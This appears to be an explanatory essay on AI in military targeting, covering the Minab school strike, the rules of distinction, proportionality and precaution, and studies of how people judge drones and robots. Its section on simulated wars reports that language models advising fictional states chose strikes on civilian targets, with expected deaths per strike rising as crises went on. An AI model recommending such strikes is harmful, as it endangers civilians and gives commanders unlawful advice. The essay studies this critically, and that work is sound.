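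### How commanders decide on a strike

Armed forces differ in the details, but a planned strike usually goes through six steps:

1. A commander sets an aim, such as stopping the enemy's navy from laying mines.
2. Analysts look for people, vehicles and buildings whose loss would serve that aim, and record what each one is and where.
3. Planners choose a weapon, an aim point and a time, and estimate how many civilians would die.
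4. Lawyers check the plan against the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own limits on when it may fire.
5. A commander with enough authority approves the plan, changes it or rejects it.
6. A crew carries out the attack, and analysts later assess the damage.

People may go through all this in minutes when a target is moving, while a fixed building can stay on a target list for years before anyone attacks it.

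To estimate civilian deaths, planners combine the weapon's blast radius with the type of building and the number of people likely to be there at that hour. The American military calls this estimate the non-combatant casualty value and uses it to decide who has to approve a strike. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, a strike with a value of 30 had to go to the defence secretary or the president for approval during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That threshold was an internal rule, so a strike below it could still be unlawful.

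Militaries use AI in strikes mainly to find targets and plan attacks. The main American system is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Air Force Times reports that Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, classifies targets and recommends weapons. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that planners can click and drag to finish in minutes work that used to take hours or days.

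Some drones can also carry out the attack without further human action. Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, gives the examples of Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Punisher. Soldiers normally supervise both, and it is unclear whether anyone has used either one fully autonomously.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

The most detailed rules on attacks are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as binding custom.

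Distinction is the rule that attackers may aim only at military targets. Article 36 (2019), a British non-profit organisation that works on weapons law, sets out how this rule applies to people. Attackers may target members of a state's armed forces and people with a continuous fighting role in an organised armed group. Civilians lose their protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. Nobody may attack a soldier who is surrendering or defenceless because of wounds. Attackers who are unsure of a person's status must presume that the person is protected.

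Attackers may target a building or other object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A power station that runs an enemy radar may meet both conditions, even if it also supplies homes. A school normally meets neither, and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that places such as schools are civilian.

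Once a target has passed that test, the proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty gives no number for "excessive". Suppose that bombing a bridge would probably kill three civilians. If an enemy division is about to cross it, a commander may well judge the strike proportionate. If the division crossed yesterday and nobody else needs the bridge, destroying it would bring almost no military advantage, so the same expected deaths would make the strike unlawful. Proportionality depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, so a strike that turns out worse than expected is not unlawful for that reason alone.

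The duty of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons, methods and targets that keep civilian harm as low as possible. They must warn civilians if circumstances permit, and must call off an attack if the target turns out to be protected or the harm would be excessive. This duty applies even to a proportionate strike. Suppose bombing a depot would probably kill four civilians at noon and none at midnight, with the same military result. Four deaths might not be excessive for a large depot, but the attacker still has to wait until midnight.

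### What happened at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian deaths in war, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. In April, an Iranian prosecutor put the total at 156, down from an earlier official figure of 168.

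On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, not a drone, but commanders choose targets for both in much the same way.

Later reports said the building had once been part of a military compound. Gizmodo reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies intelligence to the American armed forces, had labelled it a target and passed the label to Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and written a note about them. The note went unseen because computer systems were not connected, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report.

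Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. In March, anonymous officials told The New York Times that AI was unlikely to be the cause and that human error was more probable. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a September Bloomberg report that listed over-reliance on AI as one contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Both accounts could be true, because people had recorded the wrong label long before the war, and fast planning software may then have left planners less time and less reason to question it.

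The official findings might settle this, but the Pentagon has not published them. Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. An official said of the later delay that the failures went back years and needed further examination. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff to expect nothing before the elections of 3 November (Crust News, 2026, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*). The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reviewed the role of AI in the war.

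Most of what the public knows about the cause therefore comes from leaks. The leaked accounts conflict about AI, but all describe the intelligence as out of date.

### Did the planners know who was there?

The people who planned the Minab strike thought they were attacking a military site. Officials had the wrong intelligence and mistook the school for an arms depot, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). CNN's sources said the military thought the site was a Revolutionary Guard naval base.

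If either belief had been correct, the expected number of dead children would have been close to zero. Software that minimised expected deaths would have approved the strike, and so would software that protected the person most at risk. A better moral rule would have made no difference, because the planners had the facts wrong.

A recent photograph might have helped. Semafor reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared those images with older ones. The school had its own website, and an Associated Press analysis, in WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*, found features visible from the air that could have identified it as civilian.

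Planners can roughly estimate the value of such a check. Suppose they think a building on an old list has a 1% chance of having become a school, in which case a strike would kill 150 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 150 = 1.5, although the record shows none. With 1,000 such buildings on the list, about ten would be schools. The law is stricter than this calculation, because planners with real doubts about a building must presume it is civilian, however low the expected number of deaths.

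The strike did not necessarily break the rule of distinction, because Heller says the rule prohibits intentional attacks on civilians and the leaks describe a mistake. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the rule when they say a weapon violates it simply by being unreliable at recognizing civilians. The more pressing legal question at Minab is whether the attackers did enough to verify the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

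Software might do some of this checking better than people. Heller points out that distinction often depends on recognising objects and actions. A uniform marks a soldier, and a soldier who wants to surrender has to show it, for example by raising both hands. Comparing old and new images of a building is a similar task. Article 36 considers harder cases, in which a detected firearm does not make its holder a lawful target, even when the software also has data on clothing, gestures and location. Heller accepts that intentions sometimes matter, as when children play with toy guns near a soldier. So the case for software is much stronger for a fixed building than for a crowd in which some civilians carry guns.

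### Could the attack have waited?

The tram driver will kill someone whatever he does, but an attacker can usually wait, choose another target or do nothing. The campaign group Article 36 stresses that people deciding on an attack may hold back even when the target is lawful. Arkin's ethical governor relies on the option to hold back.

Waiting would probably have saved most of the children at Minab. The school had begun to close because the war had started, and teachers were calling parents to collect their children. According to Airwars, many bereaved parents said they had half an hour or less between the first notice and the strike. The building could not move, and a few hours later it might have been almost empty, even if nobody had corrected the record.

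Delaying an attack can also carry risks. An opening attack relies partly on surprise, and a missile launcher left intact in the morning may be used to kill people in the afternoon. This is a reason to weigh the risks of waiting against the harm that waiting would prevent. A trolley case leaves out that comparison because the driver has only two tracks and a few seconds to choose.

Delay also gives people time to correct mistakes. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. That figure isn't the time spent on each decision, because many teams work at once and planners had prepared some of the targets earlier. But if a proper last check took 20 minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 333 hours of work, so 14 teams would have to work for a day without a break. A force that speeds up its planning without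 adding people to check the results will have to either check less or wait.

### Can military advantage be counted in lives?

The trolley driver compares five deaths with one, while a commander applying the proportionality rule compares civilian deaths with military advantage, which have no common unit. Sinking a ship may save lives later, but usually nobody can say how many or whose.

DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, propose to create such a unit. The three US Air Force officers divide a decision into four steps: listing the options, listing the possible results of each, estimating their probabilities, and deciding how much each result is worth. Algorithms would do most of the work in the first three steps, and commanders alone would do the fourth. In their example, a commander gives 1,000 points to destroying an enemy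 aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet. Destroying one carrier without loss then has the same value as destroying two and losing two jets:

1,000 = 2 × 1,000 − 2 × 500

If the commander strongly prefers one of these results, the points are wrong and need changing.

This makes a commander's priorities visible and leaves a named person responsible for them, but the commander would also have to put a number on civilian lives. At −10 points per death, the software would allow up to 99 civilian deaths to destroy one carrier; at −100, it would allow up to nine. The law doesn't specify either number, and a commander might reasonably want a different one for each operation. DeWees and colleagues suggest that commanders could set the values in advance so that machines can act at full speed, but commanders would then be assigning a value to civilian deaths before anyone knew which street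 the target would be on.

A points system also cannot replace the rule of distinction, which forbids deliberately attacking civilians whatever the military advantage. If software only added up values, a large enough advantage could outweigh the penalty for bombing a market on purpose. The software would have to remove every unlawful target from the list before scoring the rest.

### Who made the decision?

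Trolley cases have one person at the switch, whereas the decision at Minab was spread over many people and more than six years, from the analyst's note in 2019 to the launch. Those involved included the people who maintained the database, the agency that passed on the label, the planners, the commander and the crew. According to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), the plan for the formal investigation was to interview everyone from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike.

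Any of them could have been conscientious and still have contributed. A lawyer who reads that a building is a naval facility may correctly advise that it is a lawful target. A ship's crew launching a cruise missile from far away cannot see a playground. Testing the moral judgement of the last person in the chain, or of software that replaced that person, would not have uncovered the old label.

An Australian experiment shows why the last person's view of the scene matters. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 military cadets to act as the gunner of a remote weapon. Each cadet watched 12 short clips of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and decided each time whether to shoot. The stranger might be carrying a rifle or a camera, for example. Some clips had labels like those AI software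 adds to video, and some of the labels were wrong.

The labels, right or wrong, made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets relied on what they saw. This is mildly reassuring about gunners who can see the person in front of them, though an experiment of this size could have missed a small effect. It is much less reassuring about planners who approve a building as a target from a database, because they have no observations of their own to check the label against.

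Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He added that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors, and that armed forces rarely ask for features that would help prevent them. One possible feature would refuse to pass on any target without a recent image, which would require no theory of how to compare lives.

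### Does everyone in danger have equal protection?

Foot's five workmen and the one on the other track all have the same claim not to be killed, but the law of war protects people to different degrees. Normally a soldier is a lawful target, even when asleep, and a civilian is not. A soldier who surrenders becomes protected at that moment. The proportionality rule does not count enemy soldiers' deaths as civilian harm.

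A rule that counts every death equally can conflict with the law of war. Suppose an attacker can delay an enemy offensive equally well by bombing a barracks or a fuel depot. The barracks holds 40 soldiers and no civilians. The depot has no soldiers, but bombing it would probably kill three civilians who live beside it. Software that minimised all deaths would choose the depot. Under the duty of precaution, the attacker should choose the barracks, because the two targets offer a similar military advantage and bombing the barracks puts no civilians at risk.

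Many people would find the lawful answer hard to accept if the 40 soldiers were conscripts defending their country against an invasion. The law of war applies the same rules to both sides, whether or not a side was right to fight, so an invader who follows them can lawfully kill a great many defenders. *Handle With Care* (2023) argues that autonomous weapons could comply perfectly with the law and still be used to kill wrongfully on a massive scale. Software that obeyed the law would meet a minimum standard, but people would still have to judge whether the war justified using it.

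### What if the enemy knows the rule?

Choosing a military target differs from the trolley problem because an enemy can learn how the attacker decides and adapt. If a drone never fired when its camera detected a child, enemy commanders would have a reason to keep children near their weapons, so a rule that saved lives at first could later put more children in danger. A rule that ignored the children would remove that incentive, but it would treat them as if they had no protection. The law forbids using civilians as shields, but when an enemy does so, the attacker must still weigh the harm to them in deciding whether to fire.

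Fighters can also pretend to be civilians or to surrender, so some critics conclude that autonomous weapons would have to recognize people's intentions. Heller answers that such tricks have worked on human soldiers for centuries, so the fair question is whether machines would do worse. A machine that does not fear for its own survival could even wait longer before firing. This is a good answer for a single encounter, but every drone in a fleet may run the same program, so a disguise that fools one drone may fool them all until engineers change the software.

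Armed forces can respond by controlling the surroundings, for example by moving civilians out of an area before sending in autonomous weapons. Article 36 warns that this may gradually reverse the presumption of protection. Anyone who stayed behind, perhaps because they were ill or had nowhere to go, might then have to prove they were not a target.

None of this explains Minab. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Iran had disguised the building, and anyone who looked could have found signs that it was a school.

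### Language models in simulated wars

Armed forces that use language models to suggest targets need to know which targets the models tend to suggest. Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute tested this in an October 2025 paper, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*. Unlike a trolley case, the test gave the models many options and many turns.

Each simulation had six unnamed countries in a crisis, all run by the same language model. On each of 14 turns, every country chose from 30 possible actions and explained its reasoning. A separate program summarised the results, and the countries responded on the next turn. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1), with ten set in each of three regions of the world.

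The benchmark has four measures:

- how often a model chose to strike a purely civilian target;
- how often it struck a "dual-use" target, such as a power station, which may or may not be lawful;
- the average number of civilian deaths to expect from the civilian and dual-use strikes it chose;
- the expected deaths from the worst such strike in each simulation.

All three models chose some civilian targets, with what Drinkall calls breach rates ranging from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 0.90. Each simulation had 84 turns, 14 for each of six countries, so LLaMA ordered about one civilian strike every 24 turns and Gemini about one every 93. LLaMA's strikes also had a higher average number of expected civilian deaths, at 28.4 compared with 17.6 for Gemini's.

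The models' strikes were expected to kill more people as the crisis went on. Across the simulations, the average rose from 16.5 expected deaths per strike in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test with only one question per model, at the start, would have missed this increase.

These failures differ from the one at Minab because the models chose civilian targets from a written list, so a mistaken label or an old photograph does not explain their choices. Even with perfect military intelligence, an officer would have received worse advice from LLaMA than from Gemini.

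The results are of limited use as a forecast. The models were general-purpose versions without military training, and newer ones may behave differently. Drinkall compared the models with one another, not with human officers, and the estimates of expected deaths were assigned for the simulation. Drinkall also notes that a language model cannot break the law of war, because only people have duties under it. The benchmark therefore measures how often a model would give a commander unlawful or dangerous advice, and a commander who followed that advice would still be responsible for doing so.

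### When a strike does resemble a trolley case

Defenders of the comparison can reply that in some strikes, the threat and the bystander are both known. In *Eye in the Sky*, the team can see the terrorists preparing their attack and the girl selling bread, and nobody mistakes her for someone else.

This reply is right about the film's central choice, but the team reaches that choice only after trying to avoid it. The team sends an agent to buy the girl's bread so that she will go home, and an officer looks for an aim point that would lower her risk. The law requires precautions of this kind. The remaining question is proportionality, which means whether the danger to the girl is excessive compared with the advantage of stopping the attack. A trolley case can help people think about that question because it takes the answers to all the others as given.

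It can also make the answer look easier than it is. Suppose the girl has a 45% chance of dying in the strike, and the cell would kill 30 people if its attack succeeded. Counting expected deaths favours the strike whenever the chance of a successful attack is above 0.45 ÷ 30, or 1.5%. A commander who followed that rule could put a child at grave risk on a very weak suspicion. The rule seems reasonable in the film because the threat is clear. When the evidence is an old file and a blurred image, following the same rule would lead to strikes on people who were no threat. Foot's objection also still applies, since the team would be injuring the girl to help others.

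Some philosophers think that trolley cases have done harm in this way. *Deadly Drones, Killer Trollies* (2022), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, says that the radical view of individual rights behind such examples has "nourished the practice of remote war and targeted killing". That is hard to show, because governments had military and political reasons for targeted killing that had nothing to do with philosophy. A narrower and more convincing worry is that officers who train on trolley cases practice choosing between two options but not questioning the facts they are given. A more useful exercise would let cadets ask questions, such as what a target building is used for and when someone last looked at it.

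## How do people judge a drone that makes such a choice?

The team in *Eye in the Sky* consists of people, and viewers can imagine being in their place. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017) gave members of the public a very similar story but varied who made the decision. A missile strike on a terrorist compound would put a child's life at risk, while cancelling it would protect the child but risk a terrorist attack. The decision-maker was a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an artificial intelligence. Each participant read that this agent had launched or cancelled the strike, then judged whether the action was wrong and how much blame the agent deserved.

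### Half the participants would not judge the drone

The first of the three studies had 720 participants. Of those asked about the drone, 51% denied that it could be a moral agent, and 29% of those asked about the AI said the same of the AI. Malle and colleagues left these people out of the analysis. The paper's summary reports the responses slightly differently, with 72% of respondents comfortable judging the AI and 51% the drone. The summary of a longer version published in 2019 gives the same figures.

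The two machines faced the same decision, so the gap between them probably comes from the words "drone," which suggests an aircraft, and "AI," which suggests something that thinks. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), in which people rated 14 kinds of AI and 12 other things, also found that people see more moral agency in some AI systems than in others.

After the exclusions, the results compare the half of the public willing to blame a drone with a group judging the pilot, whom hardly anyone would refuse to judge. If people who accept a drone as a moral agent also differ in how readily they blame anyone, that could explain some of the difference between pilot and drone. But including people who think the question makes no sense would not have produced meaningful blame scores either. Stuart and Kneer (2021) note in *Guilty Artificial Minds* that philosophers consider it absurd to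 blame a robot, yet in study after study some people do.

### Same advice, different blame

In the second and third studies, participants also said what the agent should do. Between 80% and 83% said it should launch, and the share was almost the same for the pilot, the drone and the AI. So participants who were willing to judge a machine gave about the same advice for it as for a human pilot.

People blamed the pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it. The machines showed the opposite pattern, but only after the researchers had removed the overall effect of the decision. Suppose, for illustration, that people give the pilot 50 points of blame for cancelling and 30 for launching, and give the drone 44 and 38. The gaps are 20 and 6, which average 13. Once that average is subtracted, the pilot's gap is 7 and the drone's is -7, so the drone seems to attract more blame for launching.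 In the raw scores, however, people still blame it more for cancelling. The result therefore doesn't mean that the public would prefer a machine to cancel the strike.

The effect was also small. The asymmetry was 7.2 points in the first study and 9.6 in the follow-up work, or 0.22 and 0.26 standard deviations. When two groups differ by 0.22 standard deviations, a randomly chosen member of the higher group gives a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. An effect this size could matter in a debate involving millions of people, but it would not reliably predict how any one person will react.

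### Is the pilot covered by the chain of command?

Malle and colleagues think people see the pilot as part of a military hierarchy. A pilot who launches is doing what superiors want, and those superiors share the responsibility. A pilot who cancels is going against them and needs a good reason. People less readily place a machine in that hierarchy, so they excuse it less for launching and blame it less for defying superiors when it cancels. Participants also explained their judgements of the human and the machines differently.

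The third study tested this reading and gave it only weak support. One version of the story gave the pilot authority to make the decision, which should matter if orders protect the pilot from blame. The result had a p-value of .07, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. Researchers usually want less than 5%. For what the paper calls a "mere" drone, the blame pattern was not statistically significant. The chain of command remains a plausible explanation, but researchers would have to repeat the test with more people to confirm it.

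Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, put more weight on imagination, arguing that people can picture what the pilot went through and supply a justification, but cannot do so for a machine. They conclude that machines will have to state their reasons. *How Humans Judge Machines*, a book comparing Americans' reactions to human and machine actions, proposes that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. An experiment could distinguish between these rival explanations by keeping the decision the same and changing whether the child survives, or by giving the drone a written order from a commander.

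### Do people expect machines to sacrifice one for many?

Two years before the strike paper, some of the same researchers reported that people do hold robots to a different standard. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, told 316 people about a runaway train in a coal mine with four miners on board. A repairman, or a repair robot, can divert the train onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. Participants expected the sacrifice more strongly from the robot than from the man.

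The second of the two experiments produced these figures:

| | Called it wrong | Average blame (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman diverts the train | 49% | 60 |
| Repairman does nothing | 15% | 12 |
| Robot diverts the train | 13% | 40 |
| Robot does nothing | 30% | 29 |

Later papers usually repeat the finding that people blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing. But people blamed the robot more for acting than for doing nothing, even though fewer of them called the action wrong.

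People blamed the repairman heavily for acting, whereas they blamed the pilot in the strike story more for holding back than for striking. This fits the chain-of-command reading fairly well, since nobody had ordered the repairman to kill a miner. But the stories differ in other ways too. For example, the miner on the side rail is certain to die, while the child is only at risk.

The difference between man and robot in the mine study disappeared when the story changed. An early draft of Scheutz and Malle's later chapter, *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, had the train slow down by hitting the one miner, which saves the four. This is close to Thomson's loop case, where the victim's body is the means of rescue. Of 199 participants, 36% said it was wrong to divert the train and 16% said it was wrong to do nothing, for both the man and the robot. The order of the questions also mattered.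 Among people who judged the robot first, 33% thought it wrong for the robot to divert the train, compared with 24% of those who had just judged the man. Scheutz and Malle add that the new wording stressed saving lives, which may explain some of the change.

Later work has mostly moved away from the idea that people want machines to follow different moral rules. According to Chen and Xie's *The Alignment Target Problem* (2026), a 2025 review by Malle's group of 13 of its own studies found that people applied similar norms to humans and robots in trolley-style dilemmas. People still blamed the two differently, because they excused humans more readily for doing nothing. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, by Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, found similar patterns of blame in Japan and the United States.

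Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, gave 628 people stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine both contributed to a harm. In the first two of their three studies, people blamed whichever one had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine.

The exceptions point in different directions. Chen and Xie cite a 2023 study by Chu and Liu in which more people thought a robot should sacrifice one person as a means of saving others than thought a human should. They also cite Kneer and Viehoff, who found in 2025 that people more often want an AI than a human to choose fairness over the greatest total benefit when sharing out something scarce. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 people in which a robot could rescue either one innocent victim of an accident or the two people who had caused it.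 Participants thought better of the robot when it rescued the innocent victim.

The last two findings are more relevant to a failing drone than any of the findings about trains. They suggest that people might object to software that always minimised expected deaths, especially if it steered towards someone who had nothing to do with the flight. But none of these experiments involved a falling aircraft, and the last two findings are about whom to help, not whom to injure.

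### When people remember the programmers

A robot at a railway switch follows instructions that somebody wrote, even though it seems to act alone. Chen and Xie asked 1,002 American adults about the runaway mine train and pointed this out to half of them. One group judged a repairman, another a robot, a third a robot "programmed by the company's engineers", and a fourth the engineers themselves for programming the robot to divert the train.

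| Who participants judged | Diverting is permissible | Should divert |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The programmers | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Approval was similar for the repairman and the robot, but fell by about ten percentage points when the robot's programmers were mentioned. Chen and Xie call this a marked shift towards rule-based morality, which is a little strong, since most people in every group still approved. When people were asked what should happen, the drop was statistically clear only compared with the robot whose programmers weren't mentioned, not with the repairman.

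Even so, this experiment is the closest to what a drone company does, because the company writes a rule long before anything fails. The German ethics commission on automated driving thought that choosing in advance could make it more acceptable to minimise the number of victims, as long as everyone's risk fell. The participants instead found it less acceptable. Chen and Xie suggest that some may have been uneasy about turning a tragic exception into a standing policy. Others objected to letting a machine decide at all. A language model sorted the participants' written explanations by theme, and this objection was the main theme for 7.6% of those judging the robot alone and 12.4% of those whose story mentioned its programmers. However, the story did not say that the policy would lower every miner's risk in advance, so the experiment did not test the commission's argument. An experiment on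 drones could add that information and test whether approval recovers.

### Advice from a robot

Someone may think a drone ought to launch and still not want it to make that decision. *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* reports nine studies on driving, law, medicine and the military. The studies found that people disliked leaving moral decisions to machines even when the results were good, partly because they thought machines cannot fully think or feel. The studies also looked at ways to make machines more acceptable, including limiting them to advice.

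People seem more comfortable with software that checks moral decisions than with software that makes them. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), 302 participants rated their preference for AI at 46.9 on average for monitoring whether others followed moral rules, and at 34.5 for making the moral decision. A common reason for preferring AI was that it has no ulterior motives.

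An experiment at the US Air Force Academy found that advice can still change the decision. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) describes 62 cadets who spent three months working in a simulated command centre with an assistant that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. Each cadet then chose among five ways of dividing the deaths in an imaginary war, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians.

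After making their first choice, the cadets received written advice from their assistant to minimise total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing all the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant and ten of the 21 with a human assistant changed their answer, about 48% overall. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed again. Sixteen of them returned to their first choice.

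The robot and the human appeared equally persuasive, but the groups were so small that the true difference could be about 25 percentage points in either direction. Every cadet heard the two pieces of advice in the same order, so the second may have worked because it came last or because it was closer to what most of them already believed. No group answered three times without advice, so it is unclear how many cadets would have changed their minds simply because they were asked again.

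"I do not trust the morals of a computer," one cadet wrote, and others agreed. Yet as a group the cadets followed the robot's advice about as often as a person's. Most of those who changed their decision gave their own reasons, such as the lower number of deaths, and few said they were obeying. Unlike the Australian cadets, who saw video clips, they had only numbers and a piece of advice. If the civilian deaths were deliberate, following the first piece of advice would also have violated the rule of distinction.

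### What can a survey settle?

Surveys can give an armed force or a drone company a fair idea of what blame to expect and whether the public will accept a machine in a given role. If people blame pilots more for cancelling a strike than for launching one, pilots who know this have a reason to fire when the law of war requires them to wait. Commanders could counter this by promising to back anyone who holds fire because of doubt. A delivery company could ask residents under its routes which rule for choosing a crash site they would accept, and might learn that they care more about whether the same houses are always at risk than about the expected number of deaths.

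Majority support doesn't show that a decision is right. Lushenko (2022) asks why the public seems to consider French drone strikes in Africa more legitimate than American ones when the continent, the threat, the type of drone and the civilian casualties are the same. Lushenko treats legitimacy as what people believe about a strike, separately from whether it complies with international law. If people can judge two such similar strikes differently, their opinion depends on something other than the harm the strikes cause.

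The same caution applies to the 80% who would launch the missile. They may be right, but their number doesn't answer Foot's objection that the strike injures one person in order to help others. Participants also knew from the story that the compound held terrorists, while the planners at Minab had no such assurance about their target.

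## Can such a choice be given to a machine?

When Malle and colleagues asked people to judge an autonomous drone, about half denied that it could be a moral agent. Some philosophers go further and argue that nobody should let a machine choose who dies. But "giving a machine the choice" can mean several things, and an argument against one may not work against another.

### Following a rule, interpreting an aim, setting values

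People decide in advance what makes one crash site better than another, and the planner applies that rule to find the best site. The Milan planner sent its simulated drone to a farm field that no engineer had picked, but engineers had chosen the weights and data that ranked it first. Ethan, the Liverpool program, followed its ranking of harms in the same way.

A language model has a looser task, because it must interpret a broad aim in situations nobody foresaw. GPT-5's landing instructions, for example, did not specify whether avoiding people mattered more than avoiding obstructions. When the model preferred a highway to a cluttered car park, it in effect treated clutter as worse than endangering drivers. Interpreting an aim can therefore mean settling a question of value that people, perhaps without noticing, left open.

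A machine that set its own values would go further. It might conclude that its ranking was unfair to the lone gardener and override it. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, suggest that engineers lose responsibility for a system only when it can choose its own ends. A simpler system may do calculations that amount to weighing reasons, but its programmers have fixed its ends. None of the drones or landing programs described so far sets its own values, and it is hard to see why an operator would want one that did.

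Autonomous weapons mostly follow rules too. Someone chooses the area and the type of target, and the software attacks whatever matches. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier. This was probably the first time autonomous drones had killed people. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said AI had identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

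Such weapons may also involve some interpretation. A neural network that has learned from examples what a soldier looks like applies a description that nobody wrote down. A weapon that judged proportionality by itself would have to interpret far more, because the law gives no number for "excessive" harm.

### Can anyone write morality down?

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that morality probably cannot be reduced to rules that someone without moral judgement could apply correctly in every situation. War has many cases that are hard to cover with rules. Children may be climbing on an old tank in a playground. A sensor may not be able to distinguish a badly wounded soldier, who is protected, from one lying in ambush, who is not. The simulated smart home that left its occupants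 in a fire showed that even a short, sensible-looking list of rules can go wrong.

The philosopher Don Howard, who has defended what he calls virtuous autonomous weapons, would avoid writing morality down as a list. In a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, people become good through practice, example and correction, and Howard thinks that a learning machine could develop something similar. But this gives up an advantage of written rules such as Ethan's, which engineers can read and check by proof. Learning from examples also does not guarantee consistent verdicts. The language models that changed their verdicts when a story's narrator changed had learned from an enormous number of human examples.

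Another suggestion is to have the machine refer difficult cases to a person. The philosopher Robert Sparrow replies that the machine would first have to recognise these cases, which may take as much judgement as resolving them. A program can easily flag two crash sites with nearly equal scores, but it cannot detect that its designers forgot to include something important.

A more modest answer is to limit the machine to a job that needs few rules. There are few civilians underwater, and tanks and warships have distinctive shapes. Sparrow accepts that machines might reliably identify military targets in these cases. However, they would still struggle to recognise a crew that was too busy keeping its ship afloat to fight.

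A failing civil drone has an even narrower task, because it only has to compare a few kinds of harm and come down. Its rule will have gaps, and some can be serious, as the ranking that put a power line before people shows. But without the rule, a drone with a dead radio link and 40 seconds left would have no wiser person to decide for it. It would glide straight ahead or drop, and the engineers who left it to do so would have chosen its crash site by a cruder rule.

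### Does a machine need the right reasons?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser make a second argument, which would apply even if a machine always gave the right answer. They imagine a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group. He obeys the law of war and kills only lawful targets, yet something about his killing them seems wrong. An autonomous weapon does not hate anyone, but it does not act for moral reasons either. In this respect it resembles a soldier who feels nothing about the people he kills.

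One reply is that the relevant reasons belong to whoever launches the weapon. A cruise missile has no reasons of its own, and people ask why the commander fired it. This reply works well when the software follows a narrow rule, but less well when it has to interpret a vague aim, because the commander may then have had no reason for attacking that particular person.

It is also unclear how much weight the objection should carry. Suppose that conscientious soldiers would kill ten civilians in a village by mistake, and machines would kill five. The soldiers' better motives would be little comfort to the five additional people killed. Those motives might still decide the matter if both forces killed the same number of civilians, but they seem too weak a reason to justify many extra deaths.

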